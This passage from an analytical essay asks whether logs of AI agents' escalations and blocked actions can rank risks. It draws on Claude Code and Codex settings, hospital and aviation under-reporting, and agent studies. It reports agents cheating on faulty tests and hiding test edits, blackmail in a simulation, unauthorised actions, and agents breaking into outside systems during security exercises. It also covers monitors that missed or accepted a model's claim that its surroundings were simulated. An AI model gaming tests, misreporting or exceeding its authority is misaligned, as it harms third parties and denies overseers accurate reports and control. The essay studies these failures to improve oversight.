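Both companies also help users turn their own records into settings. Claude Code has a built-in command, /fewer-permission-prompts, for people who keep approving the same things. According to the guide *fewer-permission-prompts*, it scans past sessions for common read-only calls and adds a prioritised list of allow rules. The guide advises against using it for commands whose safety is uncertain. Masaoka, in *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, recommends it to users who aren't sure which commands to allow.

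This applies the proposal's method in the opposite direction, loosening controls where log entries are frequent. Counting works reasonably well here because read-only calls can't delete or change anything, so the number of prompts is a fair measure of the time a rule would save. A read-only call can still open a file full of passwords, so some risk remains.

A newer command, /auto-mode-setup, drafts a description of a company's systems for the reviewer model. Anthropic says the command reads the project's files and the names of sites, storage locations and commands from recent sessions, but never the user's messages. If auto mode has blocked several actions and the user hasn't yet described any trusted systems, Claude Code offers to run the command. The user has to accept or discard the whole draft, and can edit individual entries only afterwards.

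OpenAI suggests that users ask Codex to analyse past reviews before they change its permissions. If too many routine actions need review, it recommends adjusting the sandbox, for example by adding a folder for temporary files or allowing the exact command that runs a project's tests. It warns that broader rules often remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard.

Anthropic advises users to add an exception when the reviewer model repeatedly flags a routine pattern, and to add a block for destructive risks that the default rules miss. Users can easily find repeated flags in a log, but they have to learn about missed risks from somewhere else. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. He did this because he didn't want Claude to write to people on his behalf, and he didn't cite a count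 of bad messages.

Anthropic has loosened some of its default rules and added others. In March, it listed pushing directly to a project's main version among the actions to block, but the rules now allow this in the repository where the agent is working. Anthropic hasn't published the reason, but it names pushes to a company's own repositories among the most common false alarms, so frequent blocks may have contributed. Over the same period, the list of blocked actions grew to more than forty entries. Some are very specific, such as deleting files from a shared temporary folder by pattern instead of by name. A rule that detailed could easily have started with a single incident, though Anthropic doesn't say where it came from.

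Both companies mainly used records of real work to measure and reduce needless interruptions. The records also gave them examples of agents' mistakes, some from denied actions and some from incidents that people discovered later. The companies relied more on planted commands, synthetic attacks and outside testers to estimate how many dangerous actions get past the reviewer. Neither company describes choosing its next control by counting log entries.

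### What outsiders can check

The companies may do more with their logs than they have published. Anyone can read the default rules of both reviewer models, and OpenAI has released the code of Auto-review. But Anthropic has not disclosed how many incidents its log contains, how many of the 52 test cases came from denials, or which rules cause the most false alarms. OpenAI has not published the commands its reviewer flags most often. Without these figures, outsiders can't make a frequency ranking for either company or compare it with the controls the company built.

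Even professional evaluators see little of the internal evidence. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, including with classifiers that block actions. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment is the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight, and they did not have the level of access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators.

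METR later had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from the report, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic could object to publishing detailed records of what agents attempt inside the company for the same reason. A few trusted evaluators might then see those records, but other developers could not learn from them.

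## Why the number of reports depends on who reports

The frequency ranking is meant to show how often each risky situation comes up, but even a developer with full access to its own log can count only the occurrences that were logged. The missing entries can distort the ranking if some kinds of situation are logged at a much higher rate than others. AI models differ a great deal in how readily they escalate, and the people who run reporting systems for hospitals, medicines and aviation have had a similar problem with human reporters for decades.

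### Occurrences and entries

The reporting probability of a situation type is the chance that an occurrence produces a log entry. If a situation comes up *N* times in a month and its reporting probability is *p*, the developer can expect *N* × *p* entries. Companies often run several models, and each may have its own probability, so the full formula adds them up:

expected entries = *N*₁ × *p*₁ + *N*₂ × *p*₂ + …

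Here *N*₁ is the number of times the situation comes up in one model's sessions, *p*₁ is the probability that the model reports it, and so on for every model in use. The formula assumes that each occurrence leaves at most one entry. When some leave more, for instance because an agent retries a blocked action, *p* is the average number of entries per occurrence and can be greater than 1.

Suppose a company's agents try to run programs from unknown sources 1,000 times a month, and half of these attempts produce a log entry. The agents also open password files they don't need 2,000 times a month, and a tenth of these produce an entry. The log will contain about 500 entries for unknown programs and 200 for password files. Ranking the two problems by number of entries puts unknown programs first, although the agents open password files twice as often.

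The more common of two situations gets more entries only if its lead in occurrences outweighs any disadvantage in reporting probability. Password files come up twice as often but are one-fifth as likely to be reported, so they get fewer entries. They would have come first with a reporting probability above 25%. Apart from chance variation in small counts, the order would be right if the reporting probabilities were equal or happened to be higher for more common situations. A developer who has only the log can't check whether either condition holds, because each count combines *N* and *p*.

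The log can rank the two situations in the wrong order even if each model reports both at the same rate. Suppose a cautious model reports half of all risky situations and a less cautious model reports a tenth. If the 1,000 unknown programs all come up in the cautious model's sessions and the 2,000 password files all come up in the other model's, the log again has 500 entries for unknown programs and 200 for password files. For the ranking to be right, the models would also have to encounter a similar mix of situations, which is unlikely in a company that uses a cheap model for some jobs and an expensive one for others.

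Log entries can come from fixed rules as well as from models. A rule that requires approval for every unfamiliar website triggers a prompt each time, so its reporting probability is close to 1, except in sessions that bypass checks. A refusal happens only if the model detects a problem and stops. The 400 website prompts in the earlier month of logs could therefore be close to a complete count, while the 3 refusals to copy customer records could be all the cases, or 3 out of 300.

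### How readily models ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured how willing eight language models were to hand a decision to a person. They began by working out when a model ought to do so. Asking costs somebody time, and acting on a wrong answer costs more. A model that is right 80% of the time pays the cost of an error in one case out of five, so it should ask if asking costs less than a fifth of an error. In general, a model keeps expected costs lowest if it escalates whenever its chance of being right is below

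1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error).

If an error costs four times as much as asking, this threshold is 75%.

A model can apply the right threshold and still escalate at the wrong times if it misjudges its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises expected costs, and that a larger bias raises them more. With a 75% threshold, a model that overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points asks for help only when its true accuracy is below 65%. A model that underestimates its accuracy by 10 points asks for help whenever its true accuracy is below 85%.

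To find out what thresholds models use in practice, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had models predict human decisions from four large datasets: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case came with a hint of known accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers fitted a line through each model's escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. They call the point where the line crosses 50% the model's implicit threshold.

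The last column below applies the cost formula in reverse to show the ratio of error cost to asking cost at which each threshold would be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | About 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | About 2 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | About 5 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | About 7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | About 11 times |
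| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | About 12 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even when the hint is always right. All eight models escalated less as the hints became more accurate, but at the same accuracy, some escalated far more often than others.

Models from the same family also differed, in ways a developer couldn't have predicted from their names or sizes. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points higher than the smaller one's, but GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. On a separate dataset of ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, the smaller Qwen model escalated 68% of cases and the larger one 93%.

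DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints. To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, they found the level of hint accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and test condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low in one group of loan applications and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments.

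This is a problem for ranking by frequency even if a company uses only one model. GPT-5-mini would escalate some loan applications that it could handle well and act on some comments that it was likely to get wrong. A developer who ranked its escalations by frequency might conclude that loans needed a control more urgently than comments did.

Instructions and settings also affect whether a model escalates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as asking, and the share of cases in which it made the better choice between acting and escalating rose from 64.7% to 75.8%. With more reasoning as well, it reached 87.1%. The smaller Qwen model improved very little with only this information or only extended reasoning, but went from 62.0% to 78.8% with both. Developers often have other reasons to change these settings, such as speed or price, and may not expect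 the change to affect their logs.

Training had the largest effect. After learning from worked examples of the cost calculation, the smaller Qwen model made the right choice almost every time, including on the film data, which it hadn't seen in training. But when it had no hints on hotel bookings and loans, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and was right about 84% of the time. An agent in ordinary use rarely gets a reliable figure for its chance of being right, so this kind of training may not make it escalate consistently.

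The experiments differ from an agent's real work in several ways. The models answered questions with two possible answers and used no tools, and a wrong prediction about a film is not a safety problem. They were also told to choose between acting and escalating every time, whereas a working agent has to think of asking. The eight models are older or smaller than those behind today's leading agents. The specific thresholds therefore probably don't apply to working agents, but large differences between models may well persist, since they appeared across four developers' models and several kinds of task.

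Even an ideal agent would escalate at different rates in different companies. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies agents that can pass a task to a stronger model partway through. The stronger model may also be wrong, which makes asking less worthwhile. Once the agent has finished its answer, it should hand over if its confidence is below a threshold, which is the stronger model's accuracy minus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from an error. If an error is four times as bad as asking and the stronger model is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 65%. If the stronger model were always right, it would be 75%. Two companies could therefore face the same risks and have different logs only because one has a better reviewer.

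Shaikh also proves a limit on how much an agent loses by escalating at the wrong times. The limit depends on how well the agent estimates its chance of success. The most damaging cases are those in which the agent is confident and wrong, and an escalation log is likely to miss them. Shaikh's evidence is mainly mathematics and simulation, with one trial on a pair of small coding models that confirmed two of three predictions.

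### Changing the model

Switching to a more cautious model can change which types of entry are most common, even if the new model is more cautious about everything. In another invented month, an agent makes 100 changes to a live database, with 70% confidence in each, and installs 300 software updates, with 85% confidence in each. It asks a person whenever its confidence is below its threshold. The table uses three of the thresholds that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured.

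| Threshold | Entries for database changes | Entries for software updates |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0 | 0 |
| 81% | 100 | 0 |
| 91% | 100 | 300 |

When the agent's threshold for acting rises from 81% to 91%, software updates move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The 400 decisions and the agent's confidence in each are the same in every row.

Real models don't switch so sharply. In the experiments, escalation rates mostly fell gradually as accuracy rose, though for some models they went up and down along the way, so a real upgrade would probably cause a smaller and less regular shift. It would also change how well the agent does its work. If software updates rank higher after an upgrade, you can't tell from the counts whether the new model is worse at them or just asks about them more often.

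The number of blocks depends on the reviewer model in the same way. If a company changes its reviewer, as Anthropic did when it switched to Claude Sonnet 5, comparing blocks from before and after the change may measure the difference between the two models.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju recommend that organisations measure a model's escalation behaviour before deploying it. Judging by how GPT-5-mini behaved, organisations would have to measure it separately for each kind of task, and again whenever they changed the model or its instructions.

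### What hospital staff report

US hospitals must track harm to patients to take part in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. They rely heavily on incident reports from staff. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), an investigation by the inspector general of the US health department, compared these reports with harm that outside reviewers had found.

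The investigators took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the patients' records, and physicians examined the suspicious cases. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The investigators asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each event, and received answers for 293. Staff had reported 40 of these (14%), including only 2 of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. Some hospitals may have lost or withheld old reports, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

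A low reporting rate affects a ranking only if the rate differs between types of harm, as it did for these five types from the sample.

| Type of harm | Events found | Events reported |
|---|---|---|
| Delirium or another mental change caused by medication | 29 | 7 |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |
| Pressure ulcers, early-stage or unstaged | 19 | 5 |
| Low blood sugar caused by medication | 17 | 2 |
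| Falls with injury | 5 | 5 |

Falls tied with these pressure ulcers for second place by number of reports, although sixteen types of harm in the sample were more common than falls. One of them was fluid overload, the second most common type. None of its 24 cases was reported, while all five falls were. The numbers are small, but chance is a poor explanation for that difference.

Hospital administrators explained why staff hadn't reported particular events. For 62% of all the events in the sample, they thought staff hadn't seen the event as something to report, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or the harm was a known side effect. For 8% of events, the reason they gave was that this kind of harm happens frequently. Staff can therefore become less likely to report something because it is common, which makes the number of reports a poor measure of frequency. Something similar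 happens when a programmer gets tired of a prompt and tells Claude Code not to ask again.

Falls happen at a definite moment and are a frequent focus of hospital safety work. Administrators worried that under-reporting could draw resources towards such events and away from problems that develop slowly, such as blood clots. An agent's log may be skewed in the same way, because a single forbidden command can match a rule, while a task that goes wrong over forty ordinary steps may not match any.

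Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports, so harm that was hard for nurses to notice was probably less likely to be reported. Reporting rates for the same kind of event can also vary widely between places. Hospital staff reported all five falls in the sample, but nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that led to major injury and a hospital stay, according to a 2025 finding listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. The nursing homes used a different reporting system, which may explain part of the gap.

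The inspector general reported on hospitals again in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events among patients discharged in October 2018. Their systems had captured 94 of the events (35%) and missed 49%, and investigators couldn't tell whether the remaining 16% had been captured. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

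The newer study also counted events that hospitals found by means other than staff reports. Hospitals found most of the 94 through reviews of medical records or real-time monitoring of patients, so the rise from 14% to 35% in ten years doesn't show that staff reporting improved.

Some events get lost at a later stage. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examines whether hospitals reported the same 94 events to outside authorities. According to Fierce Healthcare, rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and they reported five. The chance that an event reaches an outside authority is therefore the chance that the hospital captures it multiplied by the chance that the hospital then passes it on. A model developer that collects logs from its customers similarly receives only what the agents logged and the customers agreed to share.

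The share of harm that staff report may be even lower in some hospitals. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm among the same 795 patient records from three hospitals: voluntary reports by staff, an automated search of the codes that hospitals assign when patients leave, and a review of medical charts. In the chart review, trained reviewers looked for signs of trouble, such as an abnormal test result or an antidote, and investigated each one.

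Together the three methods found 393 harmful events. Chart review found 354, the automated search 35 and voluntary reports 4. None of the 4 voluntary reports concerned a death, although the sample contained 8 deaths. The hospitals all had well-established safety programmes, so a lack of interest in safety is unlikely to explain why so few events were reported voluntarily.

Classen and colleagues defined harm broadly and counted events whether or not anyone could have prevented them, which raised the total. They all had ties to the institute that developed the chart review method and helped pay for the study, so they had some interest in the method's success. But a modest bias would not explain a gap of 354 to 4. A separate, more thorough review of all patient information at one hospital found that chart review had identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered harm, while voluntary reports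 had identified none.

### Drug reactions and aviation reports

Drug regulators depend on doctors and others to report suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with a more intensive search for side effects. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported.

Under-reporting was lower for serious reactions in five of the ten studies of general practice, where a median of 80% went unreported, compared with 95% for all reactions. But in five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. A safety team therefore can't assume that ranking by reports will give extra weight to the cases that matter most.

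The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98% unreported, which means the share of reactions that people reported ranged from 18% down to 2%, a ninefold difference. Some of this must come from differences in how researchers did the studies, but it gives a rough idea of how large a lead in entries a developer would need before trusting it. If situation types in an agent's log differed ninefold in their probability of being reported, a developer could conclude that one type was more common than another only if it had more than nine times as many entries. In the earlier invented month, the 90 blocked deletions and 3 refusals would pass this test, but the 400 website prompts and 90 deletions would not. No one has published a comparable range for agents, and it could be wider, because an agent's log mixes automatic prompts with a model's own decisions.

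The number of adverse drug reaction reports depends partly on who makes them. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) write in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that their 2009 review found a strong link between under-reporting and what health professionals knew and thought about reporting. Two hospitals that prescribe the same drugs to similar patients could therefore send in very different numbers of reports.

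An agent doesn't run out of time at the end of a shift or fear blame from a colleague, and software writes its log entries automatically. The figures for hospital staff are therefore a poor guide to permission prompts, which appear whenever a rule matches. The figures are more relevant to refusals and to reports an agent makes on its own initiative, because the agent has to recognise that something is wrong and treat it as worth raising, which is where hospital staff most often failed.

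Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have used the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 to report incidents voluntarily and in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the system and NASA runs it. Someone who files within ten days of an incident gets limited immunity from penalties. The FAA acknowledges that some people may report mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule, though it says this is becoming less common. The incentive probably produces more reports of rule violations than of hazards that nobody could be penalized for.

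Because of such influences, the FAA warns that the data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Ranking situation types by their number of entries is such a use. The searchable database also contains only a selection of the submitted reports, fewer than 20% according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

Reports by air traffic controllers jumped from about 1% of the system's usual annual intake to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, its director, Linda Connell, told Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. This was around the time that controllers got a new reporting programme of their own. Controllers later sent fewer reports directly to the system, and most of their reports now go through the new programme. Their mistakes are unlikely to have increased tenfold and then fallen back within a few years, but an analyst who had only the counts could easily have mistaken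 the change for a safety crisis followed by a recovery.

### When more reports are good news

An increase in reports can be a sign that safety is improving. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators HHS OIG interviewed said their data were sometimes hard to interpret, for example because a rise in one kind of report could mean either more harm or better reporting. A hospital where staff feel able to admit mistakes may be safer than one where they don't, and also have more reports. The FAA likewise links better reports to growing confidence in its system.

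Agents can show the same pattern. Gomez's coding agents cheated less often once they could report faulty tests. The log alone would have shown a new type of problem appearing just as the agents' behaviour improved. Under the proposal, the developer might respond by building another control, or by restricting the reporting tool because it seemed to be causing trouble.

Reporting systems are still useful. The FAA says in the same passage as its warning that aviation reports can be very effective for identifying hazards. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* calls the written accounts an exceptionally rich source for research, policy and training, although NASA doesn't verify them. One believable account is enough to show that a hazard is worth looking into, even if a thousand similar incidents went unreported.

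Hospital administrators value reports for much the same reason. They told the inspector general that staff accounts gave them more detail about the circumstances and likely causes of an event than other methods did. Although they knew the counts were incomplete, many sorted reports into preset categories, looked at how often each came up, and might then review the more frequent ones more closely. This resembles the proposal for agents, except that hospitals use frequency to decide what to investigate, not directly what to build.

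A developer could use an escalation log in the same way. If it records 500 separate incidents of one type, that type has come up at least 500 times, which may be reason enough to investigate it, whether or not it is the most common. A type with only three entries may still deserve attention because of what those entries contain.

In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported, and only 5 of the 40 contributed to a change in policy or practice. In most of the other cases, the hospital had decided that the event didn't point to a wider problem. Three of the five were part of a review that covered many events. The other two each led to a change on their own, without anyone having to count how often such events occurred.

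## Harmful actions that leave no escalation

Some types of harm may never appear in a log, as happened with fluid overload in the 2012 sample of hospital reports. An agent's log can have the same kind of gap if the agent causes silent harms, which are harmful or unauthorised actions that lead to no refusal, escalation or block. If every harm of a type is silent, a developer who relies on the log won't know that the type exists.

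Even a low reporting probability often gets a type into the log eventually. If the reporting probability is *p*, the chance that *n* occurrences produce at least one entry is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the reporting probability is 5%, a situation that comes up 60 times has a 95% chance of appearing in the log at least once, and one that comes up three times has a 14% chance. The formula assumes that occurrences are independent, which is optimistic because an agent that overlooks a risk once will probably overlook it again for the same reason. A type of situation with a reporting probability of zero never appears in the log, however often it comes up.

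### Reports on known faults

A researcher can find out what a log leaves out only by comparing it with a separate record of what happened. Gomez had such a record because each of the nine programming problems in the experiment with coding agents had a documented fault. The eight models attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions: no extra help, a reporting tool, a written policy against cheating, and both the tool and the policy. The agents therefore had the reporting tool in 720 runs.

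The agents filed a report in 154 of those runs, and 153 of the reports named the real fault. Monitoring of the agents' visible reasoning and code comments found the real fault in 275 runs. At least one of the two methods found it in 348 runs, and both found it in 80.

| Where the agent named the fault | Runs |
|---|---|
| In a report and in its reasoning | 80 |
| In a report only | 73 |
| In its reasoning only | 195 |
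| In neither | 372 |

In the 195 runs in the third row, the agent identified the fault and had a tool to report it, but filed no correct report. Some models did this much more often than others. Claude Fable 5 named the fault in its reasoning or comments in 176 of its 225 runs, but reported it in only 13 of the 90 runs where it had the tool.

The 372 runs in the last row are harder to interpret. One problem had its only fault in hidden tests that the agents couldn't read, and neither reports nor monitoring found it more than a handful of times. Another had a fault that never changed whether a solution passed. These two problems account for 160 of the 720 runs, so a good part of the silence may have been unavoidable or harmless. (Two overlapping counts like these can also help to estimate how much both methods missed.)

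The runs that matter most for safety are the 73, out of 720, in which the agent cheated. The agent filed a report in only two of them. Gomez takes this small overlap as a sign that an agent that reports a fault doesn't go on to exploit it. That is a good result for the tool, but it also means that almost all the reports came from runs in which the agent didn't cheat.

The type of situation could still appear in the log, because agents responded differently to the same problem in different runs. The problem agents cheated on most was also the one they reported most often. A developer who read those reports would have learned that the test was faulty, but not that other agents were cheating on it.

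Agents disclosed even less when they had to volunteer the information in their submitted answer. Across the four conditions, they edited a test file in 95 runs and disclosed the edit in 3 of them. In 70 of the 95, the solution was correct anyway, so the agent may have seen nothing worth mentioning. But in ten runs the edited test let a wrong solution pass, and the agents disclosed none of those edits. Two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 edits, so the disclosure rate describes those models better than agents in general.

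The reports were precise but incomplete, and they might be less complete in ordinary use. Gomez told the agents that reporting a problem is always preferable to gaming the tests, but they used the tool in only 16.4% of runs when they had it alone and 26.4% when they also had the policy. However, Gomez included only models that had cheated in at least 8% of their runs without help, and other models might have behaved better.

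An earlier study by Gomez tested ten models in a simulated scenario from Anthropic in which a model can pursue its goal through blackmail. The share of runs with a harmful action fell from 38.73% to 1.21% when the models had an escalation channel. Wiser Human, the organisation behind the study, reports 0.85% for the best combination of measures it tried. Under the proposal, a developer would wait for log entries before building a control for this situation. But the escalation channel was itself the control here, and most of the entries could only have come after someone had built it.

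### Stopping and overstepping as competing outcomes

The same agent may report a problem in one run and work around it in the next. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes this with a method from survival statistics, the study of how long it takes until something happens. An agent keeps attempting a task until it finishes, stops safely (by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a person), or oversteps, meaning that it causes an effect outside its authority. These outcomes compete because whichever comes first ends the run.

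Overstepping takes both an agent that tries it and an environment that lets it succeed. Bouke therefore writes the chance of overstepping at a given attempt as

*e* = *a* × *b*,

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and *b* is the chance that such a try succeeds. When a control blocks the try, the run continues and the agent may try again.

Let *h* be the chance that a run ends at a given attempt in any of these ways. If the chances stay the same throughout, the probability that a run has ended in an overstep by attempt *K* is

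(*e* ÷ *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ].

If the agent can go on indefinitely, this approaches *e* ÷ *h*. An agent can't finish an impossible task, so the result depends on whether it stops or oversteps first.

Bouke's model was developed to compare incidents with safety tests, but it also shows what would reach an escalation log. Safe stops and blocked attempts to overstep produce entries, but successful oversteps usually don't. Suppose an agent is given an impossible task, and each time it tries the task, it has a 2% chance of stopping and a 5% chance of trying to overstep. The table shows the expected results for 100 such tasks if the agent continues until it stops or oversteps.

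| Tries that succeed | Blocks | Safe stops | Oversteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| One in five | 133 | 67 | 33 |
| All | 0 | 29 | 71 |

The agent has the same tendencies in every row. With complete protection, the log gets 350 entries and nothing bad happens, while with no protection it gets 29 entries and the agent oversteps 71 times. If these were three situation types at one company, ranking them by number of log entries would put the safest first and the most dangerous last.

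Limiting the number of attempts reduces both the harm and the number of log entries. If every attempt succeeds but the agent gets only ten, it oversteps in 37% of runs and stops safely in 15%. In the remaining 48%, it runs out of attempts, which leaves no entry unless the software logs that separately.

Real agents' tendencies aren't constant. After a block, an agent may give up or look harder for a way round. Bouke acknowledges that *a* depends on the environment as well as the agent. Even so, the gap between trying and succeeding can be large. In one study Bouke cites, a model tried prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%.

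Few safety tests measure both how often agents overstep and how often they stop safely. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agents and found that 87 recorded oversteps or broken rules, 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 20 did both. The usual test can therefore show that an agent overstepped, but not how often it would have stopped and told someone.

### What the incident reports show

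Bouke also audited 22 documented incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent exceeded its limits or tried to. According to the reports, the agent carried on instead of stopping or escalating in 13 of them. Five reports don't record whether the agent stopped or escalated. In the remaining four incidents, the agent stopped, tried to stop, or escalated in some form. Google's Gemini, for example, stopped in all three of its intrusions once it identified the target as real.

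These counts can't show how often agents stay silent. An agent that asks for help in time rarely causes an incident, so the sample leaves out most of the good outcomes. The reports can also be hard to classify, and a second reviewer agreed with the first about stopping in 77% of cases. The incidents can still show how a serious event happens without an escalation, and a few have unusually detailed records.

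The largest incident took place during a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI in 2026. Agents that were supposed to practise on prepared targets improvised a message board, and several hundred of them broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Bouke quotes, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. OpenAI listed impossible tasks among the causes of the incident.

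The agents looked for workarounds and didn't report that the tasks were broken. METR's investigation found that they did this even though they "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". According to Gomez, the agents already had the answer they needed, but continued the intrusion for days because they mistakenly thought the scoring system would check how they had obtained it. If they had reported this belief to a person, that person could have corrected it.

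OpenAI later named "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns behind the incident. It also concluded that its monitoring would have flagged the activity more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched the monitoring on for these tests.

In another case the agent did try to stop. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task that had become impossible, but a second misconfiguration kept the abort command from working. According to Anthropic's account, which Bouke quotes, the model then "attempted to give up seven more times" before it broke into outside systems.

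A log that records only completed escalations would omit these attempts. Bouke therefore recommends separate records of whether an agent tried to stop and whether the software let it. Only one of the 22 incident reports records whether the agent had any way to stop, and it does so because that way had failed.

In a similar case, a research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for it on the open internet and broke into the systems of unrelated companies. Anthropic replayed the run but told the model that it could end the task with a command if the environment had failed, provided it gave a reason, and that it would face no penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

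In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. The model then used a password from one of these systems to enter that firm's live database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated has no reason to report a risk. Reviewers can make the same mistake. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed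 this incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

Nobody learned of these events from an escalation by the agent, and some took months to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the Opus 4.6 incident because it overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August, seven months after it happened, while preparing transcripts for METR. Bouke lists a case in which OpenAI took 54 days to detect that an agent had reached an Australian government statistics portal.

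A deliberate search can miss less serious behaviour too. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it noted minor misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and it suspected there were others.

### How often agents overstep without asking

Tests on prepared tasks can measure how often agents exceed their authorisation, which incident reports can't do because they don't record the total number of runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. In one, the user asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum, but the agent also posted a reply from the user's account. The researchers turned these cases into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare. Four models ran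 each task in three kinds of agent software and at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs.

No control blocked the unauthorised actions, but the agent could finish every task without taking them. It could also contact a simulated user at any time. The simulated user approved proposals that were within the task, refused the others, and never brought up the limits unprompted.

Agents overstepped in 1,315 runs (19.2%). The rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, software and reasoning effort, but higher reasoning effort made no difference overall. Zhang and colleagues also recorded when the agents contacted the user.

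| When the agent asked | Overstepping runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,002 | 76% |
| Only after the first overstep | 214 | 16% |
| Before the first overstep | 99 | 8% |

In at least 92% of the runs where the agent overstepped, it gave no warning. Even the 99 early questions may have been about something else, since the simulated user refused every proposal to overstep.

Agents contacted the user in 24% of runs with an overstep and in 35% of runs without one. We would expect this if asking keeps agents within their limits, and Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped less often when they asked before finishing (14.0% of runs) than when they didn't (21.6%). They caution that asking may not have caused the difference. Real users, unlike a simulated one, also don't always answer and can get tired of questions.

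How much goes unreported depends heavily on the model, as the earlier results on escalation thresholds suggest. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped at similar rates, in about 18% and 20% of their runs. But Sonnet asked the user something before finishing in 45.6% of runs, and Gemini in only 8.3%. In 334 of its 337 overstepping runs, Gemini asked nothing before finishing the task. A company that used only Gemini could have a nearly empty log and still have as much overstepping as one that used Sonnet.

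Zhang and colleagues chose situations that had tempted agents before, so the 19.2% does not estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. It also does not measure the rate of harm, because 481 of the 1,315 overstepping runs were on tasks where the unauthorised action caused no direct damage, such as reacting to the user's own code submission. But the true number of oversteps could be higher, because the researchers counted only actions they had listed in advance.

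### Why no entry appears

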